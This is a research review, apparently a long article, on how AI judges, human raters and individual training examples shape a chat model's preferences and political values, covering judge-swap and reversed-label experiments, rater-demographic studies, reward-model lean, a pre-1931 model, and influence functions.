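| Cat | +0.90 / −0.32 | +5.47 / −7.87 | +2.13 / −4.44 |
| Lion | +1.98 / −0.28 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +8.01 / −4.12 |
| Panda | +1.04 / −0.31 | +0.29 / −1.07 | +4.47 / −0.01 |

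Every normal run moved the model towards the animal and every reversed run moved it away. DPO had the largest effect for cats and lions. The cat and lion judges had almost the same effect when measured as half the difference between normal and reversed labels, at 6.6 and 6.7. The lion judge's normal figure was much higher than the cat judge's (9.51 against 5.47) because of a shift that both lion models, normal and reversed, shared relative to the control.

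The design of the neutral control may partly explain this shared shift. The score is always zero when the two prompts are identical, so the researchers ranked the control's lists by their plain probability instead. This meant the neutral judge rewarded typical lists, while the score used with the animal-loving judges subtracted that typicality. Comparing normal and reversed labels avoids the problem, at least for DPO. In SFT, the reversed model imitates the rejected lists, so the two models learn from different text.

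Several results were weak. After DPO with the panda judge, the model trained on normal labels preferred pandas more than the model trained on reversed labels did on only 52% of the questions, which is close to chance. Magistrali and colleagues also ran a second round in which the trained models wrote new lists. They write in their abstract that traits strengthen over such rounds. This held for all three animals with SFT, but with DPO the gap between normal and reversed labels shrank from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas.

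The method also failed in a more typical setup, where the judge saw two lists and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". With normal labels, the trained model preferred cats more than the control did on 82% of the questions, and lions on 72%. With reversed labels, the figure was 100% for both animals, so the normal-label results can't be read as successful transfer. When the two trained models were compared directly, the one with normal labels showed the stronger preference on none of the 50 questions about cats and on 12% of those about lions. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate the two models, but for cats the models separated clearly in the wrong direction.

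The reported margins of error reflect variation across the 50 questions, which are all rewordings of one another, so they do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

### Forty-eight versions of one experiment

Kim and Choi ran many more repetitions, and used online training. In their paired runs, described earlier, the two judges prefer different animals. They crossed four features of the design:

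- the model, which was Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B;
- how the judge got its preference, from a system prompt or from fine-tuning;
- the content of the lists, invented words or numbers;
- the pair of animals, of which there were six, such as elephant and tiger.

This gives 48 combinations, each with 8 to 28 paired runs. In the main experiments, the judge was always a version of the model it trained. It scored each list by the list's log-probability, without subtracting a neutral score.

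To measure the result, they took 40 unfinished sentences about favourite animals and calculated how much more probable the first animal's name was than the second's as the next words. Call the average difference in log-probability B. The transferred preference is then:

S = ½ × [(change in B under the first judge) − (change in B under the second judge)]

This is the same calculation as with reversed labels, with the second animal's judge in place of the reversed one.

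Kim and Choi dropped two combinations because too few of the model's lists followed the required format. They detected a transfer after 80 training steps in 17 of the other 46, using a threshold at which 5% of detections are expected to be false. All 17 transfers went in the judge's direction, and six involved only lists of numbers. Transfers may have gone undetected in the other 29, although many of these had as many paired runs as the 17.

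The effects were small. In the 17 successful combinations, S ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08, meaning that the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by 2% to 18% between the two runs. For a model undecided between two animals, an 18% difference in the odds is a difference of about four percentage points in probability. When Kim and Choi had the models write out answers, the choice of animal moved in only two combinations, and the evidence for this does not hold up after correction for the number of tests.

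They then tested which part of the reward was responsible. Both judges scored every list during training, and the reward became:

r = c + α × s

Here c is the average of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between the score from the run's own judge and the score from the other judge. Setting α to 1 gives the original reward, while setting it to 0 leaves only what the judges agree on. In the two combinations tested, setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 and 0.084 and removed the transfer. The models still changed as much overall and still learned the format.

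This result is not very surprising, because with α = 0 both runs receive the same reward and only chance can make them differ. The test still confirms that the measured transfer depended on the judges' disagreement and not on an overlooked difference between the runs. It also shows how much a model can change when trained with a judge without learning that judge's particular preference.

### What the judges had in common

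In Kim and Choi's design, 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect was common to both judges. A judge's score for a list was almost the same as the trained model's log-probability for it, so every judge pushed the model towards its most typical output. The animal preference made up the remaining 0.4% to 4%.

Most of the change in one of these models therefore came from its judge, but not from the judge's preference for elephants. Similarly, if a chat model becomes more supportive of immigration after training with one company's judge, training with another company's judge might have had nearly the same effect.

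The exact percentages depend on the design, because the judges were copies of one model that differed only in their animal. Judges from different companies presumably have less in common. The figures also help explain why Magistrali and colleagues found larger effects. Before training, they subtracted the neutral score, which no ordinary judge does, and this removed most of the common part.

A lean that judges share is a bigger problem for political values than for animals, because swapping judges cannot detect it. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values, offers some evidence that AI graders share one. It used three graders, chosen for their different political positions, to score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced control response. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively, where positive scores mean left-leaning. The graders agreed closely,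 and all placed the balanced response somewhat to the left. There was only one balanced response, though, and it may itself have leaned left. But if the graders do share a slightly left-leaning idea of balance, a developer who used them as judges and swapped one for another would see little difference and could conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters. Detecting their shared influence would require a comparison with something outside the group, such as reversed labels or human raters.

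### When the preference did not arrive

The preference also failed to reach the model in many cases where the judge clearly had it. Kim and Choi explain this with an approximation for the first training step:

change in S ≈ η × Σ d(list) × k(list)

The sum runs over the lists the model has written, and η is the learning rate. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and k measures how much more probable the list becomes when the model's parameters move towards the first animal. If d and k are unrelated, their products cancel out, so a judge passes on its preference only if it favours lists that are linked to that animal inside the model it is training.

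The links have little to do with what the animals are like. Judges that scored invented words favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges that scored numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but the direction did not match the animals' real sizes. This preference largely remained when Kim and Choi changed the judge's instruction from loving the animal to hating it, so most of it came from the animal's name being in the prompt. In the six combinations where they compared instructions, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told it loved the animal, in three when it was told it hated the animal, and in two when it was told only that it had "read about" the animal.

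A judge's preference is much less likely to transfer to a model from another family. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with Qwen judging Llama and Llama judging Qwen. The judges' scores still reflected their preferred animal in 45 of the 46 combinations, and the models still changed during training, but no combination met the standard for an established transfer. Two larger judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, also produced no established transfers in 16 attempts. When judges scored the same lists, the animal-related part of any other judge's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with that of the model's own judge, so judges with the same preference favoured different lists.

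Kim and Choi also tested traits that developers would want to avoid. They compared judges made to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers with judges that preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. The lists still contained only invented words or numbers. Of 12 combinations with 40 paired runs each, six showed a clear effect at the end of training. The model moved towards the judge's preference in four of these and away from it in two. So even when swapping judges has a reliable effect, the model may not have become more like its judge.

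### From animals to political values

These studies make it plausible that feedback on text unrelated to a model's values can change those values. For example, a judge's ratings of cooking recipes could in principle shift a chat model's stance on immigration, and searching the training data for political content would not reveal the cause. The evidence is strongest when the judge is a version of the model being trained, as when a developer uses its own earlier model as a judge.

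These results are weak evidence of how large such shifts are in practice. The judges were told to think constantly about an animal, while ordinary judges have no comparable fixation on immigration. The models were also small, and a preference between a sloth and a lemur is probably less connected to the rest of a model's behaviour than a political view is.

The more important difference is that real candidate answers often express values. A judge that favours immigration can pick the answer that supports it, so its preference can reach the model without any hidden link between the judge and the model. This direct effect can be far larger. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs of opposing answers about immigration, the share of supportive answers after DPO changed by 59 percentage points. The animal experiments therefore don't show that a judge's political views have only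 a small effect, or that they matter only when the judge and the model come from the same family.

An experiment on factual questions supports this. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for declining to answer. The judges came from several developers and had no answer key.

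Some judges were too sceptical of answers about states that no longer exist, such as the Ottoman Empire. The researchers set four of these judges to accept only the 35% of answers they rated most likely to be correct. After training, Llama declined to name 89% to 98% of the former states' capitals it had known before, although the training set contained none of these questions. It declined to name only 1% to 6% of the capitals of present-day states.

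Two controls show how much of this came from which answers the judges rejected. Yue and Vance first replaced the judges with a correct answer key plus random rejections, adjusted so that the models declined equally often overall. Llama then declined 50% of the questions about former states' capitals, so about half of the effect came from strictness alone. They also copied one judge's rejections onto the 750 training questions and trained without any judge. Twelve of those questions were about former states' capitals that Llama could name. Changing only the verdicts on these 12 answers from all accepted to all rejected raised the share of questions Llama declined about former states' capitals it had not trained on from 31% to 97%, so those verdicts caused the difference.

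The doubt could pass between model families because it concerned a kind of question that any model can recognise. Verdicts on individual answers hardly spread to new questions. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The models were also more cautious than their judges. Llama declined to give 62% to 95% of the former states' capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

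Questions about immigration or abortion are also easy to recognise as a category, so a judge's mild lean on such a topic might likewise become a firm rule in the model. This is an extrapolation, since declining to answer differs from taking a side. Yue and Vance tried one task in which models had to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the experiment could not show whether the pattern extends beyond short factual answers.

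### Judges on political content

A direct test would be to train copies of one model with judges from different families, on answers that take political or moral positions, and then compare the copies' value profiles. The nearest published work is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026). Its aim was to stop models from treating the two political sides unequally, for example by criticising Christianity at length while declining to criticise Islam.

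They trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For half of the prompts, Gemini had first written two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. It then rated each of the model's answers from 1 (as left-wing as the first reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the second). The reward was highest for a 3, provided the answer was also substantive. For the other half, Gemini scored only how helpful the answer was.

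Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the main grader because AI models differ in how much unequal treatment they count as bias. They then repeated the grading with three other models, including the judge. The table shows how evenly the model wrote about paired topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A score of 100% would mean no detectable bias.

| Grader | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
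|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 61.5% | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% | 56.6% | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 59.8% | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 45.2% | 24.6 |

The gain does not depend on using the judge as grader, since it was slightly larger with GPT-5.5 as grader than with Gemini. But its size varied considerably between graders, and the training would have appeared much less effective if DeepSeek had been the only grader.

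The training also changed the model's policy preferences, though it did not target them. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of US policy proposals and placed it on an axis with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democratic side.

The rubric alone could explain this shift, because it rewarded the midpoint between left and right, so the shift may not reflect Gemini's political views. The reference answers could also explain it. If Gemini's right-wing references were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would lie to the right of centre. The researchers checked for a related problem by having four models write such references. GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing versions were too similar to be useful in 55% of cases, compared with about 2% for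 Gemini's. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5 throughout would therefore change the references as well as the judge.

Phan and colleagues briefly compare training judges. They report that a stronger judge reduced bias more, and that other graders confirmed this. The comparison is about the judges' capability, so it does not show whether judges with different political leanings produce models with different leanings.

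Other researchers have done the first half of the design, in which several judges label the same answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, gave four judges 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The judges were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and Skywork, a model trained specifically to compare answers. All four favoured answers that cited a wider variety of sources. A typical increase in variety (one standard deviation) raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for human experts. The four judges differed on the number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in that number lowered an answer's chance by 13 points with Skywork and by 2 points with Llama, and had no clear effect with the other two.

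Training the same model once on Skywork's labels and once on Gemma's could reveal the effect of their disagreement over the number of citations, but the effect of their shared preference for variety would mostly cancel out in the comparison. Hou and colleagues did not train any models, and their subject was not political. One search of the arXiv preprint server found no studies that train the same model under different judges and compare its political or moral stances. Such studies may exist, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much the choice of judge affects a chat model's politics.

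### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can also use dates to separate a judge's influence from that of pretraining text. If a view is newer than all of a model's pretraining text, the model must have picked it up at a later stage of training.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model of this kind. They pretrained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They then turned it into a chat model in three stages:

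1. SFT on questions and answers extracted from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.
2. An online form of DPO, in which talkie answered newly generated prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge. Claude's average rating of how well it followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. SFT on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

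Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably gives talkie some modern habits. For example, they mention that after reinforcement learning, a smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of tips common on websites. This is a change of style, but it shows how dates can help identify where a habit came from, since the old texts are an unlikely source. Yue and Vance likewise found that preferences about the form of an answer spread easily. When a judge rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

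The same reasoning could apply to values. If the finished talkie supported same-sex marriage, which hardly anyone advocated in print before 1931, that support would probably have come from Claude rather than from pretraining. However, Levine and colleagues do not report measuring talkie's values, and three features of the training would complicate such a test.

The first is that some later text got past the date filter. The 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few modern documents might therefore have introduced modern views as well.

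Claude also had two roles, as the judge in the second stage and as a conversation partner in the third. A modern view in the finished model could come from Claude's ratings or from imitating conversations that Claude took part in. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the second stage would isolate the effect of the online DPO, though the modern prompts used in that stage could also have influenced the model.

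Finally, the method works only for new views. Many political positions, such as support for free trade or for restricting immigration, were common both before 1931 and today. If talkie held one of these, we could not use the date to identify its source.

A control for the pretraining text already exists. The model page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a twin with the same architecture and amount of training compute, but pretrained on modern web text. If researchers tuned the twin in the same way as talkie, they could compare both models with and without Claude's feedback. This would show whether the judge's effect depends on the pretraining text, and how much the old text limits what the judge can change.

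*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, another historical model, which was tuned differently. Its developers pretrained it on text from before 1913, then applied light SFT with two sets of instructions and answers to keep it close to the language of its period. Comparing it with talkie would not isolate the judge's influence, because the two models also differ in their pretraining text and example answers.

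Levine and colleagues hope to use their own historical models as judges. Researchers could then train two copies of talkie on the same stored answers, one with a historical judge and the other with Claude. The two judges would have very little recent training text in common. The historical judge would probably be worse at recognising good answers, so researchers would need a third judge, modern but equally weak, to separate the effect of the historical judge's values from the effect of its ability.

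## Changing whose preferences the model learns from

A common explanation for a chat model's politics is that the model learned them from its raters. If a company hires mostly young graduates to rate answers, and young graduates tend to be liberal, their choices should make the model more liberal too. Researchers could test this by swapping the raters, as they do with AI judges, but few have, and much of the evidence is indirect.

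### How the raters came under suspicion

The explanation owes much to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), which compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the researchers read off the probability a model gave to each option, left out refusals, and compared the result with each group's answers:

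match = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and by how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If a model always picks the first of four options and everyone in a group picks the second, the match is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If everyone in the group picks the fourth, the match is 0.

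| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

OpenAI's base model matched liberals and conservatives about equally well, while the tuned model matched liberals better. The tuned model also matched people with high incomes better than people with low incomes, whereas the base model did the opposite. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best, as the base models did, but it also shifted slightly from conservatives toward liberals.

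However, OpenAI's tuned model matched both groups less closely. Its match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and its match with conservatives fell further. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which lowers the match even if that option is the group's most common answer. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a match of 0.9, while a model that always says yes has a match of 0.6.

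Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the models with an exaggerated version of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. But on religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

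OpenAI had reported that the crowdworkers who helped train InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned on human feedback, were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and that almost none were over 65. OpenAI's tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well-off and well-educated, and Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups line up with the crowdworkers. The researchers did not conclude that their method recovers who the raters were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the crowdworkers behind its commercial models.

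### From resemblance to cause

Getting from this resemblance to the claim that raters made the model liberal takes five premises:

1. The raters were mostly young and college-educated.
2. These raters held more liberal opinions than the public.
3. They preferred answers that expressed those opinions.
4. Training on their choices moved the model towards the opinions.
5. With different raters, the model would not have moved that way.

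OpinionQA and the description of the crowdworkers offer some support for the first two. However, people other than these crowdworkers may have rated the commercial models' answers. The comparison covers the crowdworkers' age, ethnicity and education but not their politics, and the polls don't cover the opinions of people outside the United States.

The study provides no evidence about which answers the raters preferred. They may have had few liberal answers to reward, since the two answers in most pairs in common preference datasets express nearly the same values. Raters with similar politics may also disagree about the same answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people rated how toxic some answers were. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected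 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Comparing base and tuned models can't establish the last premise, which is the counterfactual claim. Tuning can include example answers as well as raters' preferences, and it also makes a model's choices among the options much more decisive. A resemblance between a model and its raters can also mislead. The tuned models matched people over 65 poorly, and almost no crowdworkers were that old, but the base models also matched this group poorly, before any rater could have influenced them.

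### What people mean by "the raters"

Someone who says a value came from the raters may mean the people themselves, their instructions, the prompts they saw or the answers they chose between. A developer can change any one of these and keep the rest the same. Suppose liberal raters follow an instruction to prefer the more balanced answer. If the model becomes neutral, the neutrality comes from the instruction, and conservative raters following the same instruction might have produced it too.

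PRISM, the source of Bhatia and colleagues' test questions, shows how much the people, prompts and answers can vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people around the world rated answers from 21 models. Participants chose what to talk about, saw up to four models' answers to their first message, and rated each from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so PRISM does not show what effect instructions have.

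People's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, although they did not all see the same answers. Preferences between models also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these regional differences may be chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied a great deal.

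Participants from different groups also supplied different prompts. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region did, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did. If American raters write their own prompts, a model will therefore get more feedback on abortion, whichever side the raters take. The topic also affected which model people preferred. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones.

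The available answers limit what a rater can express. After the first message, PRISM participants compared two answers from a single model. These answers were more alike than answers from different models, and participants gave them closer ratings. Ali and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which 21 leading models showed much less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries.

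Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when different groups of people choose a model for everyone. When 100 American men picked the model they rated highest on average, participants who were not men tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample made the choice. No model was the first choice more than 45% of the time. Who the raters are can therefore affect which finished model users get. Training experiments are needed to find out whether it also changes a model's values.

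### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. They rated answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the answers came from one model without safety training, and all participants rated items from the same pool of 1,761 prompts and answers. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o mini grade the results.

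The groups' ratings differed, and so did the models trained on them. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between White and Black participants' models was 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Changing whose ratings of one quality a model learned from had no significant effect on the other quality. For example, using liberals' instead of conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity.

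How the researchers combined ratings had a much larger effect. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training only on answers with unanimous ratings. The last figure is partly due to a lack of data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Still, a developer's rule for handling disagreement can matter more than which group the raters belong to.

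The experiment nearly isolates the effect of who the raters were. However, each participant rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so two groups' models probably learned from partly different prompts and answers. Toxicity and emotional awareness are not political positions, so the difference between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings does not show that one became more liberal than the other.

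A small experiment with PRISM data did measure opinions, and found no reliable effect. It used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, each on about 600 comparisons by participants from one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). All the comparisons came from conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies. On international survey questions, training on comparisons from a country did not reliably bring a copy's answers closer to those of people from that country. All four copies' answers were closer to American and British opinions than to Chilean and Mexican ones. With such a small model and so little data, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

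Training a model on text that a group has written differs from training it on raters' choices among existing answers, because the model imitates what the group's members wrote. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, which has eleven sets of added parameters, each trained on text from one group, such as Germans or conservatives.

### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

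Real rater pools are mixed, so it also matters how a model responds to a pool that is, for example, 60% Democratic. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* examines this with OpinionQA. The researchers selected questions where two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, and fewer for two education levels and for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else. They trained on half the questions, each reworded 25 ways, and tested on the other half.

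A proportion p of the training signal favoured the first group's majority answer, and the rest favoured the second group's. The researchers varied p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In SFT, the model imitated the favoured answer. In DPO, the favoured answer was labelled as preferred and the other group's as rejected. In GRPO, the model earned a reward for matching an answer drawn from the first group with probability p and from the second group otherwise.

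The experiment used three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main comparison, only the last stage used the uneven mixture. To score a model, the researchers counted the questions on which its answer matched the first group's majority (n₁) or the second's (n₂):

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

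Amplification is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than p is, on the same side of 0.5. After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers (p = 0.60), Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, so the amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

On questions that the training covered, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. It was 13 to 17 percentage points for SFT alone, but only 0 to 8 for SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. On new questions, the models' answers also moved in the direction of the mixture, but they leaned less strongly than the mixture in 43 of the 45 combinations.

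Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable option. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would have an agreement score of 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most for SFT, but some remained.

The mathematics of preference optimisation can also, in principle, turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. If 60% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B, the reward difference that fits them is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the value these researchers used for DPO, the KL-penalised formula adds about 4.1 to the log-odds of A. A model that initially chose both answers equally often would then choose A 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would choose A 60% of the time.

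This experiment used survey majorities instead of human raters, which makes the two groups look more different than they are. On many questions, Democrats and Republicans gave a similar spread of answers, even though their most common answers differed. Real Democratic raters would often have disagreed with one another. Every DPO pair also contained two opposing answers, unlike most pairs in ordinary preference data.

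A more serious reason for doubt is that the effect mostly reversed when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the test, so that more Democratic training data went with less agreement with Democrats. They suggest that the models had learned preferences tied to the option numbers. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of the opinions a model would express in its own words.

### What later training undid and what it passed on

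The same study tested whether further training can remove a political lean. The researchers further trained eleven versions of Llama, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, on every mixture. A second round of SFT could bring all eleven to an even balance with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even balance.

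Paths that combined DPO and GRPO preserved more of the original lean. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions did not reach an even balance under any mixture. GRPO has little to learn from when nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt pick the same option. SFT's advantage may come partly from its learning rate, which was 40 times that of the other two methods.

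Balanced raters therefore do not guarantee a balanced model. If the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) favoured one side, the model may keep that lean even when the ratings are evenly split, and the raters' views would not explain it.

Models with even scores can also behave differently depending on their history. The researchers told models to disregard the question and give the answer of the group they agreed with less. Versions of Llama that had been balanced from the start switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions, compared with 7% for versions that had begun as Republican and become balanced later. These averages come from only three versions of the first kind and two of the second.

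The leans also passed to other models. The researchers took pairs of Llama versions with opposite leans, had each version answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets (common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics), and trained smaller models on the answers. The two Llama versions in a pair differed by 63 percentage points in agreement on average, and the models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points in the same direction. This small effect appeared in Qwen and OLMo models as well as another Llama. The animal preferences in Kim and Choi's experiments, by contrast, did not reliably pass between model families.

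### A left lean without political ratings

If models lean left because their raters reward left-wing opinions, a reward model trained on plain facts should have no lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three existing datasets: one on science, one on facts from Wikipedia and one on questions that tend to elicit false answers from models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the simple statements in a fourth. The researchers searched all four datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

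The starting models were three sizes of Pythia, a base model not yet trained on human preferences. To test for political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

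A reward model can thus develop a left lean without any rater choosing a left-wing opinion over a right-wing one. Raters' opinions may still add to the lean in ordinary training. Fulay and colleagues did not train chat models with their reward models, so we do not know how much of the lean a chat model would pick up.

There are several possible explanations for the lean:

- **Leftover political content.** The search may have missed some examples, and the line is hard to draw for subjects such as climate change, which is both a scientific and a political topic.
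- **Style.** Words such as "not" could be more common in both false and right-leaning statements. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that saw only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for the other three datasets.
- **Pretraining.** Pythia, whose pretraining text leans left, may have learned to associate accurate writing with left-leaning positions, and the reward models may have kept this association.
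- **The test statements.** GPT-3.5 Turbo may have made the left-leaning statements sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can carry such biases.

The left-leaning statements might also be true more often than the right-leaning ones. This could explain a lean on climate, but the reward models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. They favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

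If training for truthfulness does move models left, the lean could plausibly come from the raters' instructions. Raters who follow instructions to prefer accurate answers could make a model lean left even if few of them lean left themselves.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Another way to look for the raters' influence is to compare the reward models themselves with demographic groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven public reward models. Each model scored every option of a set of OpinionQA questions, and Elle turned the scores r into a distribution of opinions:

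P(option) = exp(r(option)) / sum of exp(r) over all options

The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the 60 groups similarly. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 would be an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This is closer to the result for the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study, which best matched moderates and people with lower incomes, than to what one would expect if the reward models had absorbed the opinions of young graduates.

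The ranking may partly come from the formula. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its distribution is nearly uniform, and it will best match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Multiplying all the scores by ten would keep the model's order of preference the same but make the distribution much sharper, which could change which group it matches best.

Two of the models that Elle tested, UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, belong to families that Fulay and colleagues also tested. Both families favoured the left in Fulay and colleagues' test, which used paired statements. A reward model can therefore look left-leaning in one test and closest to less-educated Southerners in another, so resembling one group in one test is weak evidence about who rated the answers.

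## Tracing values to particular training examples

Swapping judges or raters changes thousands of labels at once, so it cannot show which examples changed the model's behavior. Training-data attribution estimates, for each training example, how a model's output would change if the developer removed the example or gave it more weight. For a chat model that supports immigration, this method would rank the training examples by how much each one raised or lowered the probability of a supportive answer.

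The direct way to measure how one example affects a model's values is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and each would need its own training run, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead.

### Influence functions

The classical estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples, where a low loss means that the model gives the training text a high probability. Suppose one example z now gets slightly more weight. Its influence is the rate at which some output f changes as that weight grows:

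influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer that supports immigration. Its gradient, ∇f, describes how f responds to a small change in each parameter.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the other examples would resist it.

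Each of the N training examples normally has a weight of 1/N, so removing an example z changes f by about −influence(z)/N. If f is a log-probability, N is 100,000 and z has an influence of 500, removing z lowers f by about 0.005.

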